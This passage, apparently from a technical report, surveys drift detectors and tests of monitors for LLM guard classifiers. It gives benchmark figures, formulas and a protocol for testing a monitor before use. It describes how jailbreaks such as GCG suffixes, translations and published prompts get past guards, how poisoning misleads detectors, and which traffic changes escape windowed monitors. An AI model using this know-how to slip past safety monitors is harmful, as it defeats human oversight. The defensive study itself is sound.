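A detector can also look perfect if the classifier makes no errors before the change. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) found that KSWIN reached an F1 of 1.00 when it monitored a classifier's errors in simulated financial data of this kind. On streams where the classifier already made some errors, KSWIN caught only 71% of changes and raised eight or nine false alarms per thousand records. At that rate, an audit of 1,000 requests a day would produce eight or nine false alarms daily.

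Artificial streams may give a wrong idea of which changes matter. In *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues trained five types of model on 400 records and tested them on batches of 200, some with changed inputs and some with changed labelling rules. They measured how often a model did worse on a changed batch than on an unchanged one. On artificial data, both changes had a strong effect, and changed rules were more harmful. On real data, the effects were much weaker, and changed inputs were slightly more harmful for four of the five models, even though the team had artificially strengthened some of the rule changes. This matters for guard models because a new jailbreak usually changes the inputs, not the labelling rule.

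Most artificial changes also affect the whole stream, while a new jailbreak affects only a small part of it. Detectors have trouble identifying partial changes, so Aguiar and Cano (2023) built 2,760 test problems that vary how much of the data changes, described in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*.

### Fourteen detectors on seven real datasets

The evaluation framework compromises by putting artificial changes into real data. The researchers shuffled each of seven datasets to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point in the later part of the stream. They did this 50 times for each dataset and type of change. For each test dataset, they tuned the detectors on the other six.

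The data changed in four ways. *Filtering* drops every record in which a chosen input is above its median. *Permutation* rearranges the inputs. *Class frequency* drops some records from one class, and *label swap* gives one class the label of another. The table shows average F1 scores for sudden changes. SEED and STEPD compare error rates between an older and a newer window, GMA tracks a moving average of errors, and ABCD(X) monitors the inputs without using labels.

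| Detector | Label swap | Class frequency | Permutation | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| STEPD | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| CUSUM | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| DDM | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| GMA | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| STUDD | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
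| Alarm on a timer (calculated) | about 0.10 | about 0.10 | about 0.10 | about 0.10 |

The last row, which is not part of the benchmark, shows how a detector would score if it ignored the data and raised alarms at intervals equal to the maximum delay. One alarm would always fall within the permitted time after each change, so recall would be 1. Precision would equal the share of the stream that falls within the permitted time, which averages 5.5% across the seven datasets. Page-Hinkley did worse than this timer on all four types of change. GMA caught almost every change, but only 5–8% of its alarms were correct, so it was hardly better than the timer.

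The best detectors did poorly on three of the four types, with F1 scores of 0.26, 0.31 and 0.37. ABCD(X) was the exception, detecting rearranged inputs almost perfectly but missing every label swap. Gradual changes were even harder to detect, and ADWIN's recall on rearranged inputs fell from 0.55 to 0.10 when the change was gradual.

The results also depend on the classifier. The main tests used a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as labelled records arrive. In an extra test on label swaps in the electricity data, Page-Hinkley scored 0.02 with this tree and 0.78 with OzaBoost, which combines several models. The team concluded that the detectors ranked largely the same across classifiers. Still, a difference that large would matter to anyone choosing Page-Hinkley.

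Detection was easier in the benchmark than it would be in practice because shuffling removed daily cycles and other patterns that cause false alarms, and because the detectors received the true label of every record immediately.

### Random alarms and scheduled resets

When researchers don't know when a change happened, they often judge a detector by retraining the classifier after each alarm and measuring the classifier's accuracy. They assume that better alarms lead to better retraining. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) showed that this method can fail completely.

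The electricity dataset has 45,312 half-hourly records, and the task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall. Žliobaitė considered a predictor that ignores the inputs and gives the most common label since its last restart. A worthless detector restarts it at random, with probability $\rho$ after each record. If $\rho = 0$, the predictor always predicts a fall and is right 58% of the time, because the price falls that often. If $\rho = 1$, it repeats the previous label and is right 85% of the time, and between these two values accuracy rises as the random alarms become more frequent.

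This happens because the price tends to rise or fall for long stretches. If the labels were independent, repeating the previous one would be right only $0.58^2 + 0.42^2 \approx 51\%$ of the time. Žliobaitė also collected published results for 17 adaptive methods on this dataset, and 11 were less accurate than repeating the previous label.

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) reports the same flaw in other popular datasets, including one on forest types and one on poker hands. Predicting that each poker hand has the same label as the previous one gives 43% accuracy on the original dataset but 75% on the version in a widely used software package. Poker hands have no natural order in time, so somebody must have introduced the pattern when preparing the data.

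Resetting a classifier on a schedule can work as well as resetting it when a detector raises an alarm. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) tested this in *The Window Dilemma*, using a technique Bifet had described. On the electricity data, a simple classifier called naive Bayes reached 86.3% accuracy when they reset it every 60 records, compared with 82.4% when DDM triggered the resets and 82.3% with ADWIN. Scheduled resets beat DDM on nine of 11 real streams but did much worse on the other two, which contain insect sensor data. With a Hoeffding tree, they beat DDM on only four streams. These results show that high accuracy is weak evidence of good detection, though not that scheduled resets are always better.

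The detectors looked even less useful with more capable classifiers. The team retrained two ordinary random forests, which combine many decision trees, at fixed intervals, one on recent data and the other on all past data. They compared these with two online forests updated at the same intervals, one of which had built-in drift detectors. One of the two retrained forests was the most accurate on all 11 streams.

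Gower-Winter and colleagues concluded that drift detection is "ill-posed" because in practice nobody can verify most alarms and the apparent change depends on where the windows begin and end. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that a detector may add little when labels are plentiful and retraining takes few resources. An operator who can't label most requests may still need an alarm to find out that something is wrong.

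The same bias affects comparisons of label-free detectors. For *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) looked for methods that never need labels and found 61 relevant publications. They rejected 15 because their descriptions were too incomplete to implement reliably, and another 36 for other reasons, such as needing labels. Of the remaining ten algorithms, three were too slow or depended on chance.

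Lukats and colleagues tested the other seven on 11 real streams and recommended three, depending on which measure mattered most to the user. One was D3, a version of the old-versus-new classifier test described earlier. However, only one stream had known change points, so the team had to rely on indirect measures for the rest. They also found problems with lift-per-drift, an alternative to plain accuracy. They noted that none of the papers they reviewed discussed how to choose a window size that represents stable data.

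### Classifiers that recover too fast for the monitor

Minato and colleagues studied classifiers that keep learning while a separate monitor tracks their errors. Their main classifier was an adaptive random forest, which learns from every labelled record and replaces trees that perform badly. A large change can make the forest adapt faster, and if the errors stop before the monitor has counted enough of them, it never raises an alarm.

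The arithmetic is simple. After the error rate jumps by $\Delta e$, a CUSUM with allowance $\delta$ rises by an average of $\Delta e - \delta$ per record, so it needs about

$$\frac{h}{\Delta e - \delta}$$

records to reach its threshold $h$. With $h = 50$, $\delta = 0.01$ and a jump of 33 percentage points, that is about 156 records. The forest usually recovered sooner, and the monitor caught none of 100 such changes. When the team stopped the forest from replacing trees but let the existing ones keep learning, it caught 49.

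With a lower threshold of 25, the monitor missed every change that raised the error rate by less than 11 points, 8% of those that raised it by about 33 points, and 96% of those that raised it by 50 points.

On 1,080 streams of simulated financial data, Page-Hinkley detected no changes when it monitored the adaptive forest and 913 when it monitored a forest without the replacement mechanism. ADWIN detected 1,063 changes with the adaptive forest, since it compares recent averages and doesn't need to accumulate errors for as long. But in another experiment, the non-adaptive forest's accuracy was about 24 points lower than the adaptive forest's after the most severe change.

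Adaptation can also cause false alarms, because a newly trained replacement tree makes more errors at first. On an insect dataset with one true change, Page-Hinkley raised 7 alarms with an ordinary Hoeffding tree and 86 with the adaptive forest.

A frozen guard model avoids this problem because its errors continue until somebody updates it. A guard that the operator retrains every week may not, because the CUSUM described earlier takes about eight days to catch the example service's decline, and retraining could fix the guard before the alarm goes off. The guard would then block the new style, but the operator might never learn that thousands of harmful requests had already passed. Monitoring a frozen copy alongside the updated guard would preserve the evidence of the decline.

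### Fraud, malware and the chance of an early warning

In security data, opponents often change their behaviour in response to the classifier. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) defines adversarial drift by this dependence and points out that most detectors assume changes are independent of the deployed classifier. Attackers keep the methods that get past the classifier, so the changes that matter tend to be the ones it handles worst.

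Minato and colleagues tested drift detectors on three versions of a dataset on fraudulent bank account applications, and no combination of classifier and detector had an F1 above 0.11. The detectors had almost nothing to find because the classifiers' overall error rate hardly changed. This is probably because fraud is rare, so extra misses hardly affect overall accuracy, as in the example service.

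Android malware offers a longer record of how attackers adapt. *LAMDA* (2025) covers more than a million apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. About 37% are malware, from 1,380 families. Researchers can train a classifier on the early years and test it on later ones. This is a fairer test than a random split, which can train the classifier on close relatives of malware that would not have appeared until after deployment. The same applies to guards, because a random split can put variants of one jailbreak in both the training and test sets.

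*LAMDA* also contains 150,000 singletons, samples that don't belong to a larger family. If some jailbreaks are similarly isolated, a monitor that waits for 30 similar requests will never find them.

Another malware benchmark, *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), suggests a possible warning sign. It represented each app in several ways and found that the representations agreed less over time. An operator could run two guards that use different inputs, such as the text and a chatbot's activations, and watch for growing disagreement. This has the same weakness as STUDD, though, since both guards might confidently pass the same jailbreak. Falling agreement over several years also doesn't show that an alarm would come in time to help.

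None of these results shows how often a detector gives warning before accuracy falls. Sethi and Kantardzic's results on spam, phishing and network intrusion, described earlier, don't show this either, because they give average accuracy over a whole stream, not the time between an alarm and a drop in accuracy. An error-based detector can't warn before the first errors, since errors are its input. A label-free monitor could if the traffic changed before the classifier began to fail, for example if attackers first tried crude versions of a jailbreak and the classifier blocked them. But if the first version works, the traffic changes and the classifier fails at the same request. The useful measure is then how many harmful requests get through before the alarm.

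### Attacks on the detector itself

An attacker can also disrupt monitoring with misleading data. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, divided such attacks into two types. In an *instance-based* attack, the attacker adds individual corrupted records, with wrong labels or altered inputs. In a *concept-based* attack, the added records resemble each other and look like a genuine new pattern, so a filter for isolated outliers won't remove them.

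Either type of attack can disrupt the system's response to a real change. Concept-based attacks can also trigger false alarms and cause unnecessary retraining. If labels are scarce, an attacker can waste them by submitting unfamiliar records, which look worth labelling. Reviewers then have less time for real threats, even if they recognise every fake.

Korycki and Krawczyk proposed a detector based on a small neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct recent records. A change in the pattern of its reconstruction errors triggers an alarm. The detector is harder to mislead because it limits how much unusual records can affect training and ignores inputs that look corrupted.

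The team tested the new detector against five others on six artificial and six real streams, including one on network intrusion and one on attacks by networks of hijacked devices. For the instance-based attack, they mislabeled 5–25% of records. For the concept-based attack, they inserted 10–100 artificial patterns of 250 records each. The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams under both attacks, and also when only 5–30% of the records had labels. The first safeguard helped more against individual corrupted records, and the second against false patterns.

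The rankings are more reliable than the robustness scores behind them. The paper defines robustness as the share of performance that an attack removes, so lower should be better, but its tables mark the highest score as the best. By that definition, the new detector's score of 0.95 on the hijacked-device data would mean that it lost 95% of its performance. The ranking is probably right, because the new detector also did better in a separate comparison of classification accuracy.

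The attacks were fairly simple, using random wrong labels that resemble careless labelling more than the work of an opponent who has studied the detector. The researchers also judged the detectors by the classifier's accuracy after retraining, so the results don't show how many of the alarms were correct.

For a guard model, the vulnerability depends on where the labels come from. An outsider can't directly change labels from the operator's own reviewers, but if a stronger model does the labeling, text that fools it will get a wrong label. Even the lowest attack level in the study would ruin the example audit. If 5% of the 1,000 daily labels were wrong, reviewers would report about 50 false misses a day, while a real miss appears only about every four days. Label-free monitors are more exposed because anyone who can use the chatbot can add to the data they examine.

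### Changes that a pair of windows cannot see

Some changes escape a detector even with unlimited data. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) proves exactly which changes escape a detector that compares pairs of windows. The proof assumes no random variation and a distance measure that is zero only when two distributions are identical.

Suppose the traffic at time $t$ is a mixture, with a share $f(t)$ of a new kind of request and the rest ordinary. Each window then contains a mixture too, and only the average of $f$ over the window affects its distribution. The detector misses the change if and only if

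$$\bar f(W_1) = \bar f(W_2)$$

for every pair of windows $W_1$ and $W_2$ that it compares. Which changes meet this condition depends on how the detector chooses its windows:

| Windows compared | Changes that escape |
|---|---|
| Two neighbouring windows of length $l$, both moving | Patterns that repeat exactly every $l$ |
| A fixed reference and a moving window of length $l$ | Patterns that repeat every $l$ and have the same average as the reference |
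| All past data and a moving window | None that occur after the initial reference period |

Suppose homework questions make up 30% of traffic for six hours every evening and 6% at other times. If total traffic is steady, every 24-hour window contains 12% homework questions, whenever it starts. A detector that compares 24-hour windows will never detect the evening peak, but one that compares six-hour windows may raise an alarm every day.

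Simulations with MMD agreed with the theory in all but one of 25 combinations of stream and windows. The theory assumes that the detector makes a new comparison after every record. A detector that processes data in separate batches can also miss changes within a batch.

Operators can use this blind spot deliberately. The team monitored pressure in a water network, where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. The detector reacted to weekends when its windows were one day long, but mainly detected a leak when they were one week long. For a chatbot whose use follows a strong weekly cycle, windows of exactly one week should similarly keep the detector from reacting to the normal pattern.

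The theorem is less of a concern for new jailbreaks, because with unlimited data both detectors would catch a style that was absent for the whole reference period and then appears. The style's average would be higher than in the fixed reference, and its first appearance would break any repeating pattern that could hide it from two moving windows.

Real detectors have limited data, so a rare or slowly growing style can still go unnoticed. The theorem also requires a distance that detects every difference between distributions. A monitor that uses only the guard's scores doesn't meet that condition, and one that uses embeddings may not either, because different texts can have nearly the same embedding.

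### What carries over to request traffic

The detectors' benchmark rankings probably don't apply to the example service. Most of the benchmarks provide a label for every record and change a large part of the stream, whereas the new jailbreak style makes up 0.1% of the service's requests. Retraining on the latest 50 labelled records worked well in some of Gower-Winter and colleagues' tests, but it would be almost useless here because, even after the decline, 50 randomly chosen passed requests would contain an average of 0.05 misses.

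Classifier accuracy is an even worse way to judge a drift detector for a guard than for the electricity data. Only 0.5% of the example service's requests are harmful, so a guard that blocked nothing would be 99.5% accurate, which is higher than the actual guard's 98.98% before the decline. A detector could therefore appear to improve the system by triggering updates that made the guard block less.

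The limits on label-free detection don't depend on the type of data, so they also apply to harmful requests. ABCD(X) scored zero on label swaps for the same reason that no label-free monitor can detect a new usage policy when the requests stay the same.

Comparing a monitor with a timer is also useful for guards. Suppose 15 new threats arrive in 60 days, about the rate at Sangfor, and an alarm counts as correct if it comes within a day. One scheduled check a day would catch all 15 with a precision of 25%. The earlier example of a monitor with 34 false alarms a week caught 12 threats with a precision of 4%, but it covered 20 streams. Checking every stream once a day would take 1,200 checks to find the same 15 threats, a precision of about 1%. The monitor would therefore save analysts work, but only because each alarm identifies the stream to examine.

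A monitor that beats a timer on artificial changes may still fail against real attackers. Random changes affect both requests the guard handles well and requests it handles badly, while people looking for jailbreaks concentrate on what it misses. A realistic test therefore has to include attacks that people developed against that guard.

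## Testing a drift monitor on guard models

A few studies from 2026 tested drift monitors on guard models instead of on electricity prices or insect sensor data. In the largest, the monitor detected every change, typically after about 40 requests. It did much worse when the new requests were rare, when the harmless traffic was varied, and when the attacks got past the guard.

### Eight hundred runs on four guards

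Leong, whose calibration results appeared earlier, monitored the scores of four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small, with 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma have eight and nine billion. Each run was a stream of 500 harmless requests followed by 300 of one new kind:

- *Paraphrases*: harmful prompts that GPT-4o reworded.
- *Singlish*: harmful prompts in a Singaporean variety of English that borrows from other languages.
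- *Long documents*: harmful passages inside long, harmless texts.
- *Published jailbreaks*: real jailbreak prompts from public collections.
- *Suffixes*: harmful prompts followed by text that GCG, the automatic search method, had found to lower DeBERTa's scores.

The monitor measured the KS distance between the latest 100 or 200 scores and the first 100 or 200 in the stream. Leong paired each run with a separate harmless stream as a control. A run counted as a detection only if the first alarm came after the change and the monitor raised no alarm on the control. Four guards, five changes, two window sizes and 20 random seeds gave 800 runs.

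The monitor passed this test in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). The other 106 failed because of false alarms. The monitor went off before the change in 68 of them and on the control in 45, with seven runs counted in both groups. The alarm came after an average of 39.7 new requests with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200.

False alarm rates on the controls were 2.0% for Text-Moderation, 3.0% for Llama Guard, 8.0% for ShieldGemma and 9.5% for DeBERTa. These rates are for streams of only 500 requests. The example service receives 2,000 times as many requests a day, so even a 2.0% rate would mean about 40 false alarms a day.

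The table shows the average delay in requests, over both window sizes.

| New requests | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long documents | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Published jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

No guard is fastest on every change, and no change is hardest for every guard. The dilution formula explains why the pairing matters. Once $d$ new requests have entered a window of $w$, the mixing rate in the window is $d/w$. If $g$ is the largest gap between the guard's score distributions for new and reference requests, the KS distance reaches the alarm threshold $h$ when

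$$d \approx \frac{h\,w}{g}.$$

In one of Leong's tests with a window of 100, $h$ was 0.292. If the guard's scores completely separate the new requests from the old ones, the gap $g$ is 1 and the alarm comes after about 29 requests. If $g = 0.4$, it comes after 73. The gap depends on both the guard and the kind of text it scores.

DeBERTa reacted most slowly to the suffixes, plausibly because GCG had chosen them to lower its scores, but for Llama Guard they were the easiest change to detect. Leong did not test an explanation for this difference. The type of model cannot fully explain it, because Text-Moderation has the same architecture as DeBERTa but reacted faster to suffixes than to paraphrases. An operator therefore can't assume that a delay measured on one guard will hold for another.

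### What the alarms responded to

The main limit of this test is that the share of harmful prompts in the stream jumped from zero to nearly 100%. Even a guard that correctly gave every harmful prompt a high score would have set off the alarm at once. As Leong acknowledged, the test measured whether scores changed, not whether the guard became less accurate.

A fault in the long-document runs shows the difference between detecting a change in traffic and detecting that a guard is missing harmful requests. The test program kept only the first 1,000 characters of each text, which removed the harmful passage completely from 200 of the 300 examples. The traffic had changed, and the monitor raised its alarm after an average of 25 to 47 requests, but the guards had nothing to miss in those 200 examples. The paraphrases had a smaller fault of the same kind. In a sample that Leong checked by hand,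 14–20% were GPT-4o's refusals to reword the prompt.

### Rare and gradual changes

Leong also simulated streams in which new requests arrived at a constant, lower rate. Leong used these to compare the KS monitor with CUSUM and with an *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA), which MD3 also uses for margin density. In Leong's EWMA, each score counts 5% less than the one after it. The table shows the lowest mixing rate at which each monitor detected the change in at least 80% of runs.

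| Monitor | Lowest mixing rate | Delay at that rate | Delay at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 requests | 1,421 requests |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 requests | 88 requests |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 requests | 97 requests |

At a mixing rate of 12%, the KS monitor detected the change in only 55% of runs. At 4%, its window contains only about four new requests. The lowest rate in the simulation was 4%, so CUSUM and EWMA might also detect changes at lower rates, though more slowly.

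For the example service, 4% of traffic would be 40,000 requests a day, which is eight times all its harmful traffic and 40 times the traffic in the new jailbreak style. However, the new style could reach 4% within a single topic, as it did among chemistry requests in the earlier example. At 20,000 chemistry requests a day, CUSUM would take about 67 minutes to detect it. The KS test needed 2.8 hours.

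That figure is optimistic for two reasons. Leong set the thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate in streams of 5,000 requests. The chemistry stream receives four times that many requests a day, so it would produce about 1.4 false alarms a week, and 50 such topics would produce 70. The simulated scores also imitated DeBERTa's scores for harmful paraphrases, which differ clearly from its scores for harmless requests. The example guard scores 80% of harmful requests in the new style below its cut-off, so they would move the CUSUM much less.

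The size of the reference window can matter as much as the choice of test. In another experiment, paraphrases rose to 30% of the stream over 50 requests. The KS monitor detected the change in four of ten streams with a reference of 100 scores, and in all ten with a reference of 500. The smaller reference is noisier, so it needed a threshold of 0.292 instead of 0.187. At a mixing rate of 30%, the true KS distance can't exceed 0.30, which leaves almost no margin above the higher threshold. In an earlier version of the study, Leong credited a betting test with better sensitivity to weak changes, but withdrew the claim after finding that the betting test had used the larger reference.

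The slowest onset in these tests lasted 200 requests. The KS monitor with the small reference took 210 requests to detect the drift, compared with 94 when the onset lasted 50, and it missed one stream in ten. The example service receives 200 requests in 17 seconds, so these results are almost no evidence of how the monitor would handle a jailbreak that spreads over two weeks.

Leong tested MMD on embeddings too. It detected all 120 changes as soon as its window of 100 was full, with false alarms in 0–10% of windows depending on the guard. But the program checked only windows made up entirely of new requests, so the result doesn't show how MMD would perform at a low mixing rate.

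### Varied harmless traffic

The harmless requests in the main test all came from one dataset. To imitate a live service, Leong built a mixture of 3,768 harmless prompts from that dataset, public chat logs, coding questions, creative writing and longer conversations. On this mixture, the KS monitor's false alarm rate on DeBERTa's scores rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

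Recalibration makes the monitor less sensitive because it raises the threshold. The minimum mixing rate of 20% came from uniform traffic and would probably be higher for a monitor calibrated on the mixture.

Live traffic may also be more varied than this mixture. Leong removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, which excluded 62% of the creative writing. A real guard would receive those prompts and wrongly block them, and their number would rise when more people asked for stories.

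The evidence on CUSUM conflicts. In one run of the experiment, it gave false alarms on every stream in the mixture. In another run of nominally the same experiment, its false alarm rate rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong could not reconcile the two results and made no claim about how CUSUM performs on varied traffic. CUSUM did best on rare changes, but it has no dependable false alarm rate on realistic traffic, so an operator would have to measure one.

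### Attacks that fool the guard

The monitor missed the 22 successful attacks on DeBERTa in 38 of 40 runs because DeBERTa scored most of them as low as harmless requests. Llama Guard gave the same prompts an average score of 0.77, compared with 0.05 for its harmless reference. Even so, the monitor detected them from Llama Guard's scores in only 14 of 40 runs, which suggests that 22 prompts were too few for a reliable test.

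The difference between two guards' scores is a useful signal. Leong ran GCG on 100 harmful prompts, and 49 of the resulting prompts scored below 0.5 on DeBERTa. Leong then measured the gap between DeBERTa's score and a second classifier's for each of the 49, and flagged the prompt if the gap was larger than 95% of the gaps on clean inputs. This flagged 37 prompts with Llama Guard as the second classifier, 46 with Text-Moderation, and 48 with both. When Leong replaced the GCG suffixes with random text of the same length, the Llama Guard comparison flagged only six, so gibberish alone does not explain most of the flags.

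A threshold at the 95th percentile flags about 5% of ordinary requests, or 50,000 a day in the example service. General-purpose models had fewer false positives. Leong asked GPT-4o-mini to rate each prompt from 0 to 1 and flagged prompts that GPT-4o-mini rated 0.5 or higher but DeBERTa scored below 0.5. This caught 41 of the 49 attacks. GPT-4o-mini rated seven of 1,000 harmless prompts 0.5 or higher. At the prices Leong reported, rating a million requests would cost about $33.

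Those rates would make disagreement a strong drift signal in the example. The service would get about 7,200 flags a day before the decline and 7,800 after it. An ordinary change in topics could cause a rise of that size, but the share of flags that are real misses would go from 3% to 11%. Reviewers who read 200 randomly chosen flags each day would find about 6 misses before the decline and 21 after. An alarm set at 15 or more misses a day would go off falsely about once in 1,000 days and would catch the decline on its first full day about 94% of the time. The random audit described earlier uses five times as many labels and takes about eight days to catch the decline.

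This calculation assumes that the second model detects a new jailbreak style as well as it detected the GCG attacks, which may be too generous. GCG searches for text that gets past one particular classifier, so that text is unlikely to get past other models. People write jailbreaks to work on many models, so a new one might get past both the guard and the second model. Leong also tried an attack that rewrites prompts in ordinary language, but it got past DeBERTa on only one of 30 prompts, too few to draw a conclusion from. When Leong translated the attacks into Spanish, the share that GPT-4o-mini caught fell from 84% to 63%. Attackers who know about a second classifier can also look for wording that gets past both.

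The second model can also fail silently. Three reasoning models returned no score for any of 100 prompts when Leong limited their replies to 16 tokens, because they used all 16 on hidden reasoning. With a limit of 500 tokens, the same models returned a valid score for at least 99 of the 100 prompts. A program that treated an empty reply as "safe" would record no disagreement, so an operator should count empty replies and raise an alarm if they become common.

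### New harms and new attack methods

*Regime-Conditional Verification* comes closer to testing for lost accuracy. Its monitor uses a probe on Llama Guard 3's activations to estimate how likely each of the guard's verdicts is to be wrong. A CUSUM counts doubtful verdicts, separately for the requests the guard passed and those it blocked. The probe is trained on labelled examples, but the monitor needs no labels in use.

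The test held out ten categories of harm, such as fraud and disinformation, from the probe's training. Each run began with 2,000 items of ordinary traffic, then one category grew steadily from zero to 30% of traffic over the next 19,000 items. The guard missed between 10.5% and 40.9% of the harmful items, depending on the category. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, and the first alarm always came from the traffic the guard had passed, which contained the harmful items it missed.

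| Monitor | Changes detected | Typical mixing rate at the alarm | Alarms on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and CUSUM | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| KS on the guard's scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |

At a mixing rate of 11.5%, about 420 items from the new category had arrived, compared with 570 at 13.4%. The probe's advantage may come partly from a looser threshold. Both monitors were allowed a false alarm rate of up to 30%, but the KS monitor raised no false alarms, so a lower threshold might have removed the probe's advantage. On the example service, 14 false alarms in 90 streams of this length would mean about eight a day.

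The study also tested a monitor that tracks the share of the guard's verdicts that are low-confidence, much like margin density. It raised an alarm on all 90 ordinary streams because of a harmless difference in that share, which was 6.1% in the calibration data and 7.3% in the later traffic.

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked a narrower question, whether a stream of attacks contains a method the operator has not seen before. They used 11 attack methods on four chatbots, held out one method at a time, and treated the rest as known. Their monitor uses the chatbot's activations to compute a conformal p-value for each prompt against every known method. It raises an alarm only when no known method explains the recent prompts, so a switch from one known attack to another should not set it off.

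Each stream contained 500 prompts from a known method followed by 500 from the new one. A version of the monitor that uses the last ten prompts detected 45.8% of the new methods, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that used only one known method. Across the 11 methods, detection had a correlation of 0.98 with how different the new method was from the most similar known one.

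The better monitor missed about a third of the new methods, even though these streams had no harmless traffic to dilute the attacks. To use it on a live service, an operator would first have to separate attacks from ordinary requests, and the guard has already failed to do this for the attacks that matter most. The monitor could still help an operator notice new attacks among those the guard blocks, before attackers find a version that gets through. Qian and colleagues also ran the monitor alongside Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, and sent every prompt after an alarm for stricter review. If that review stopped every attack, the share of successful attacks intercepted would rise from 30.4% to as much as 40.0%.

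*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on toxic online comments, training a classifier on earlier comments and applying it to later ones. A monitor of overall wording raised no alarm while signals specific to harm changed, as the dilution formula would predict for a change confined to a small part of the traffic. However, two of the harm signals require labels: the share of comments that are toxic but missed by the classifier, and the rate of attacks on people's identity. The comparison is therefore partly between a label-free monitor and an audit.

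### A protocol for testing a monitor before use

None of these studies shows how long a monitor would take to notice a rare jailbreak on a busy service, or how many harmful requests would get through first. An operator can measure both on its own traffic:

1. Choose a date. Train the guard and set its cut-off and every setting of the monitor using only data from before it.
2. Replay quiet traffic from after that date, in its original order, and count the false alarms.
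3. Collect attacks that first appeared after the date, including some that testers developed against this guard. Run them through the guard to measure how many it misses.
4. Insert the attacks into copies of the quiet traffic at several mixing rates, with both sudden and slow onsets.
5. Make other copies with harmless changes, such as requests from a newly launched product.
6. For each replay, record when the alarm came and how many more harmful requests than usual the guard had missed by then.

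Keeping the data in chronological order avoids temporal bias, which is the term *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) uses for the problem with random splits described earlier for malware. The same review warns that data from a single moment can't show drift, however a researcher divides them. Leong's published jailbreaks illustrate this problem because, although they were real, nothing showed that they were newer than the guards.

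*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a malware detector on three months of data, fixed the cut-off, and tested it on each later month. AUC never fell below 0.9986, but the false positive rate, meant to be 0.1%, reached 0.62% in one month. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's total. The detector caught 70–96% of this malware, compared with 97–99% for known families. A tester should therefore report errors at the guard's actual cut-off, separately for new and familiar attacks.

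An unrealistic share of harmful items in the test traffic causes what *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* calls spatial bias. For the example service, sensible mixing rates would be 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of all traffic. Simulating a week of traffic at 0.1% requires 7,000 attack requests, far more than most collections contain. Testers can combine each jailbreak template with many harmful questions, but they should report the number of distinct templates. If all 7,000 requests come from only five templates, a monitor that looks for clusters will seem better than it is.

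The onsets should last days or weeks, because jailbreaks often spread over that long. A two-week onset would also test whether a rolling reference adapts to the attack before the monitor reacts. JailbreaksOverTime provides dated templates but leaves out the period before each template's peak, so testers would have to choose how quickly its use grows early on.

The most important step is to measure the guard's errors as well as the monitor's alarms. A score monitor might raise an alarm when familiar attacks double and when a new product launches, but stay quiet during a jailbreak that the guard mostly misses. By Leong's criterion it would have detected two changes out of three, but it would have missed the only one that mattered. A test that examines accuracy only after an alarm would miss cases like the one in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), where a classifier's precision fell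 substantially while KS tests and other label-free monitors gave no reliable alarm.

The number of extra misses before the alarm is a better basis for comparing monitors than the detection rate, because it reflects both the delay and the harm it allows. After a sudden decline in the example service, each day of delay adds about 750 extra misses. A monitor that takes eight days to raise an alarm would allow about 6,000, and one that takes three hours about 90. The comparison is fair only if every monitor has the same number of false alarms on the quiet traffic and uses the same reference data. It should also include a simple timer and the existing audit, since a new monitor that can't beat them is not worth running. If a monitor never raises an alarm, the tester should count the misses up to the end of the replay, so that the average includes the attacks it missed.

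The number of replays limits how precisely a test can estimate a monitor's detection rate. Leong's simulation used 20 streams at each mixing rate. If a monitor detects drift in 16 of 20 streams, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 80 detections in 100 replays, the range narrows to 71–87%. The replays should start on different days and use different attacks, because repeated samples from one stream share its peculiarities. For example, all 90 quiet runs in *Regime-Conditional Verification* came from a single stream.

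## What to do after an alarm, and when to retrain without one

A drift alarm can come from a broken log, a model update, a holiday or an attack, and retraining helps with only some of these. It also takes longer than most other remedies, so an operator should find the cause first, starting with the quickest checks:

1. Check that the monitor received complete data, and that nobody changed the guard, the chatbot or the code that connects them.
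2. Find which part of the traffic moved.
3. Label a random sample of the passed requests from that part, and a smaller sample of the blocked ones.
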